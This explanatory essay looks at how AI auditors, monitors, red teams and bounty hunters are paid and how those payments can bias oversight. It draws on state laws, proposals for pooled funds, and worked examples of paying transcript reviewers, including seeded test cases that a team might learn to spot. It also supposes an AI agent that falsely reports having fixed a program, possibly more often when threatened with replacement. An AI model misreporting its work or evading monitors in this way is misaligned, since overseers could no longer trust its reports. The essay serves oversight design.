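An AI audit is an outside check on whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors of the most capable systems need deep access to the company's unpublished information. A monitor watches what a model does and flags conduct that looks dangerous or dishonest. It is often another AI model, with people reviewing some of its flags. A red team searches for ways to make a system fail, such as a request that gets a model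 to reveal private data.

### Who pays in late 2026

Outside evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. In January 2026 they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most capable systems. Among the best-known nonprofits, METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

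AI companies mostly run and pay for their own monitoring. Red teamers may be employees, contractors who earn the same whatever they find, or outsiders who earn bounties.

| Source of money | Typical work | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary from the AI company | Monitoring, internal red teams | Pressure not to delay a release |
| Fee from the AI company | Outside evaluations | Hope of another contract |
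| Bounty from the AI company | Searches for flaws | A reason to exaggerate findings |
| Philanthropy | Nonprofit evaluations | Donors' priorities |
| Government | Public institutes' evaluations | Political priorities |

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need its cooperation. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so a developer embarrassed by an evaluator may not let it test the next model. In the earlier model, f was the future business an overseer expects to lose by flagging a client. A nonprofit funded entirely by grants can face a similar loss if it loses access.

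Free computing power can create the same dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 African evaluation projects and recorded who controlled the tests and who controlled the funding, computing power and model access. They treated a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasted, but a technology company's credits as only partly so, because the company could withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests without controlling these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval, but the study still identifies a form of dependence that a list of cash payments would miss.

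In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" access. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. They also describe tensions over whether evaluators could publish their findings and doubts that they would have enough time. Evaluators inside a company can see more, which should help them find real failures. But they work every day beside the people they are assessing, and the company can still end the arrangement.

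Kalkar and colleagues write that leading AI companies and the Trump administration have endorsed self-regulation in a voluntary accord. If companies keep choosing and paying their own evaluators, an evaluator that wants repeat business will still have a reason to be lenient.

### What Illinois and California require

Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

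The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in January 2028. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. This rules out both a bonus for a clean report and paying the auditor for each violation it finds.

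The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so a strict auditor may lose future business even though it gets its full fee for the current audit. The 2008 agreement with the credit rating agencies did not solve this problem either.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Publication gives auditors some reason to protect their reputations, but the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of their work. An omission may therefore stay hidden for years. Much of the audit also concerns whether the developer follows a safety plan it wrote itself, so a vague plan would make the audit easier to pass.

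California's approach is voluntary. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and must set the criteria by January 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must also report any relevant changes in its funding.

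A ban on unusual payments is sensible, but a market rate may not cover a proper audit. In Gujarat, the going rate for a pollution audit was well below the cost of doing one properly.

Companies in California don't have to hire an IVO. One reason to hire one is that an audit done to the state's standards can count as evidence if someone sues the company over harm its AI caused, though it does not decide the case. Earlier versions of the bill would have given certified developers a much stronger legal defence. Legislators made a favourable audit less valuable by weakening that benefit, which gives companies less reason to look for a lenient auditor but also less reason to buy an audit at all.

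### Where the fines go

An AI regulator could also have a stake in what it finds if it keeps the fines. Illinois comes closest. Only the state's attorney general can sue over the main violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The penalties go into a fund that belongs to the attorney general's office. If the office can spend that money on its own work, it effectively keeps the fines.

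The risk of over-enforcement looks modest, however, because the attorney general has to bring a lawsuit and developers this large can afford to defend themselves. Landes and Posner's faith in the courts is most reasonable in this setting. The state's emergency management agency, which runs most of the program, can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure, but that money also goes to the attorney general's fund. The agency covers its own costs by charging every large developer a share, whether or not it breaks the law.

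The EU AI Act leaves most penalties to member states, so national law determines whether a national regulator keeps the fines it imposes. The European Commission fines developers of general-purpose models, but the money normally goes into the EU's general budget, so the investigating officials do not gain from it. California's SB 813 contains no fines for AI companies.

### Paying auditors through somebody else

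Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could hire the auditors, or a regulator could pay them from a pooled fund. The money could also come from an industry levy, business customers in sensitive sectors, or a mixture of these. They do not recommend one option over the others, because there is little evidence about which works best. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they may benefit from more auditing.

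Insurers are an appealing choice because both kinds of error cost them money. An insurer that underestimates a company's risk pays more in claims, while one that overestimates it charges too much and loses the customer to a competitor. But an insurer cares only about losses its policy covers. A disaster could cost far more than the policy limit, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks. Insurance therefore seems better suited to common, moderately expensive failures than to the catastrophes the Illinois law addresses.

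Kalkar and colleagues set out a pooled fund in much more detail. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees in advance, on a scale that reflects the size and difficulty of the evaluations they need.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified.
3. A separately governed administrator invites them to submit plans for a particular evaluation. It first rejects plans that are technically inadequate, then compares the prices of the rest.
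4. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick its own.
5. The fund pays at agreed stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment.

An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would set aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. The oversight body would review the most consequential evaluations, those that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. If an evaluator's conclusions were unsupported, it would have to redo the work at its own expense.

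In the earlier model, this would bring f close to zero and raise q, the chance that someone finds an omission. It resembles the system that worked in Gujarat's experiment more closely than what Gujarat's regulator later adopted, because it includes independent checks. That is encouraging, but an AI evaluation is harder to check than a pollution reading, because two competent evaluators could run the same tests and still disagree about whether a model is safe.

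The law matters because voluntary funds can run out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on Meta for more funding.

A pooled fund would also make evaluators dependent on its administrator. If one administrator hands out nearly all the work, an evaluator that displeases it may have no other customers. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and outside oversight of the fund's budget. None of the new institutions they describe yet does this job for AI.

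Paying evaluators independently also helps little if they cannot see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for its data and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records. They suggest letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company gains less by withholding information.

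### Disclosing the payment

A cheaper reform is to make evaluators disclose who chose and paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes including this in a standard summary of each evaluation, along with who did the work, what access they had and who reviewed it.

One study scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15, the lowest of any category. Seventeen reports scored 0 in that category, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes. The three that scored 1 came from AI developers.

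These scores measure what the reports disclosed, so a 0 does not mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest. A government institute may also leave out its funding because the source seems obvious. Still, readers of most of these reports could not tell whether the evaluator depended on the developer for money.

Disclosing evaluators' contracts with developers would help readers decide how much to trust a favourable report. It would also let researchers test whether evaluators who depend on developers for income reach more favourable conclusions, which few people can study while the contracts are confidential. Disclosure would not stop an evaluator from losing a client after a critical report.

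### The case for bounties

Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to keep searching. An evaluator who has completed the agreed plan gets the same fee whether or not another day's work would have found a serious flaw.

A bounty pays for that extra search and attracts people whom a company would not think to hire. Outsiders also have less reason to protect their relationship with the company than an evaluator who hopes for another contract. When Google tripled its top reward for ordinary software flaws, it received more reports of the most valuable flaws.

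There is less evidence from AI. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programs that had offered rewards for finding bias in AI systems by late 2024. Their published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000.

Twitter ran the first algorithmic bias bounty in 2021, after users complained that its photo-cropping software was racially biased. It released the code and gave participants a week to find harms that its researchers had not already described. Entrants had to submit code that reproduced the harm, and four judges scored their work. First prize was $3,500. The organisers said that the entries covered biases well beyond race and gender, and that some entrants had no background in machine learning. So a small prize brought in ideas that a conventional audit team might have missed.

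The scoring also shows how a bounty can influence which harms people look for. Entries earned more points if a harm affected more people, so entrants had less reason to look for harms to small groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, made this criticism, according to Kucenko and colleagues. The group also pointed out that Twitter took little risk, because it had already published its own findings and partly withdrawn the software. Twitter has not run another public contest of this kind.

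The larger AI companies have kept their programs close to traditional computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Anthropic takes reports of vulnerabilities through HackerOne, OpenAI takes them through Bugcrowd, and Google runs its own program. Google's program accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it lists. Google directs reports of forbidden model output to other channels, and OpenAI has a separate form for reporting content.

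Someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous advice may struggle to tell whether reporting it qualifies for a reward. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know that channels for such reports existed. Clearer rules would probably help sooner than larger rewards.

### Reproducible failures and disputed motives

Suppose a researcher finds a request that makes a customer-service model reveal another customer's address. As with a program that crashes curl, the company can check the report by sending the request itself. If the company unfairly refuses to pay, the researcher can show the result to others.

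AI models do not always give the same answer, so the rules need to define what counts as reproducing a failure. A company might require the failure to appear in at least three of ten new attempts on a named version of the model. The version matters because an update could remove the failure before anyone checks the report. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or a blank space for other details. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the version and whether the person used the website, another company's product or an API.

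Suppose an AI agent tells its user that it has fixed a program when the program still fails. Anyone can confirm that the statement was false, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent was trying to deceive the user, since it may have misread the test results. Running the task again could produce the same false statement without showing why the agent made it.

A bounty for proving bad motives would attract false reports if reviewers often accepted them by mistake. Suppose the reward is $5,000 and a false report costs $200 to write. If reviewers accept 2% of false reports, each one earns $100 on average, which is less than it costs. If they accept 30%, each one earns $1,500 on average, for a profit of $1,300.

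Honest researchers would suffer too. If reviewers wrongly rejected 30% of true reports, a true report would earn $3,500 on average. A careful investigation that cost $4,000 would then lose money on average, even if its conclusion was right. The company would also be judging whether its own product was deceptive, which gives it a reason to reject reports besides saving the reward money.

Some questions about motives can be turned into questions about behaviour. The researcher could run the agent's task 100 times with no consequences for admitting failure, and 100 times after telling the agent that failure will get it replaced. If false reports are far more common in the second group, the company can repeat the experiment and pay for the result. Researchers on a salary or fixed fee can then debate what caused the difference, so that nobody's pay depends on the answer.

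### Four ways to pay one monitoring team

There is little direct evidence on how to pay AI overseers, so the comparison below is inferred from other fields, mainly cameras, medical audits, software bounties and pollution auditors. The figures in the comparison are invented.

Suppose an AI monitor sends 1,000 transcripts a month to a team of reviewers, and 100 of them show misbehaviour. A careful team flags 90 of those 100, a hit rate of 90%. It also flags 90 of the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Reading a transcript costs $10, so careful review costs $10,000 a month. The team could instead flag every transcript, or none, without reading them, at almost no cost.

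Each design in the table pays the careful team $36,000 before the team's costs. The last design pays a fixed fee plus a bonus based on seeded cases, which are test transcripts with known answers. The bonus is B × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) on those cases, where B is $20,000. The table omits the small cost of reading the seeded cases.

| Design | Careful team keeps | Team that flags everything keeps | Team that flags nothing keeps |
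|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per flag | $26,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $400 per confirmed flag | $26,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Fixed fee of $36,000 | $26,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Fixed fee of $20,000 plus the bonus | $26,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Paying per flag fails badly, as the earlier model predicts. Paying only for confirmed flags works much better, but flagging everything still earns more than reading carefully, because it catches all 100 real cases at no cost to the team. Somebody else has to read all 1,000 transcripts, much as curl's maintainers had to read worthless reports. Taking back about $18 for each rejected flag would make careful reading slightly more profitable than flagging everything.

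Payment for confirmed flags has other weaknesses. If the developer fixes its model and real misbehaviour falls by half, the careful team's income falls by half too, so the team has little reason to help prevent misbehaviour. The developer may also decide which flags count as confirmed, and it could save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting some correct ones.

A fixed fee gives the team no reason to flag too much or too little, but lets it save $10,000 by not reading. Many people would do the work properly anyway, out of professional pride or because a manager would notice. The bonus adds a financial reason to do so. Flagging everything scores 100% minus 100% and flagging nothing scores 0% minus 0%, so neither earns a bonus. Flagging half the transcripts at random also earns nothing on average, because it flags half of each group. The careful team scores 90% minus 10% and earns 0.8B,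 or $16,000. For the bonus to exceed the $10,000 saved by not reading, B has to be more than $12,500.

This bonus rewards accuracy without rewarding the number of real flags. A team would earn the same for good work whether a month had no misbehaviour or a lot, so the bonus seems compatible with the principle that evaluators should not earn more for finding more failures.

### When one error is worse than the other

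The simple bonus, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, treats a missed case in the example as nine times as bad as a false alarm. There are nine times as many innocent transcripts as guilty ones, so one percentage point of the hit rate is one transcript, while one point of the false-alarm rate is nine.

A company can correct for this with a weight, w:

bonus = B × (hit rate − w × false-alarm rate)

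The right weight is the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss, times the number of innocent transcripts for each bad one. The table shows the effect of this weighting with nine innocent transcripts for each bad one.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Weight | Careful team's bonus | Bonus for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 0 | −8B |
| 9 times as high | 1 | 0.8B | 0 |
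| 18 times as high | 0.5 | 0.85B | 0.5B |
| 90 times as high | 0.1 | 0.89B | 0.9B |

If the errors cost the same, the careful team earns no bonus because its 90 false alarms cancel its 90 catches. It should become more selective, since a team that caught 70% of the bad transcripts but flagged only 1% of the innocent ones would earn 0.61B. In practice a company would probably not let the bonus fall below zero.

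If a miss is 90 times as costly, flagging everything earns slightly more than careful review. This ranking is correct for this team, because the 10 cases the team misses cost more than the time it saves. But the company should not pay a bonus for work that requires no judgement. When w is below 1, the company can subtract 1 − w from the score so that flagging everything again earns nothing. At w = 0.5, the careful team would then earn 0.35B, and the company would need a larger B to give it the same incentive.

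Choosing the weight requires an estimate of how common misbehaviour is. If only 1% of the transcripts were bad, there would be 99 innocent ones for each bad one, and the simple bonus would treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, nobody may know the true rate. The harm from each error also depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag only sends a transcript to another reviewer, a false alarm wastes a little time, but if it suspends a customer's account, a false alarm also harms the customer.

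Small samples make the bonus partly a matter of luck. With 50 bad and 50 innocent seeded cases, the careful team's score would usually fall between 0.68 and 0.92, even if its work never changed. That is a difference of almost $5,000 in a month's pay. Basing pay on the average score over several months would be fairer than basing it on each month's score.

### When the team can recognise the test

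The bonus works only if the team cannot tell seeded cases from real ones. If it could pick out all 100 seeded transcripts, it could read those carefully, collect the full $16,000 with an excellent score, and save $10,000 in reading costs by ignoring the other 1,000.

A team could easily recognise invented transcripts, because they may be shorter than real ones or show more obvious misbehaviour. It will also remember cases it has seen. A company can reduce this risk by using old real transcripts on which several reviewers independently reached the same answer, and by using each one only once. Somebody outside the team should choose the transcripts and keep the answers. The company could also ask separate reviewers to guess which cases are seeded, because if they reliably guessed right, the test would no longer be secret.

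Even a secret test would leave out some of the hardest work. Disputed cases have no known answer, so they can't be used as seeded cases. The seeded cases will therefore tend to be clearer than the real ones, and the scores will overstate how well the team does on real cases. The test also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that people have already thought of. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, a large bonus would draw the team's attention towards those kinds and away from anything new.

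An independent reviewer should also repeat a random sample of the team's decisions on real transcripts, which would expose a team that was careful only with the seeded cases. To find failures that nobody has thought to seed, the company could separately pay a red team a fixed fee for open-ended searching and offer outsiders a bounty for any failure they can reproduce.
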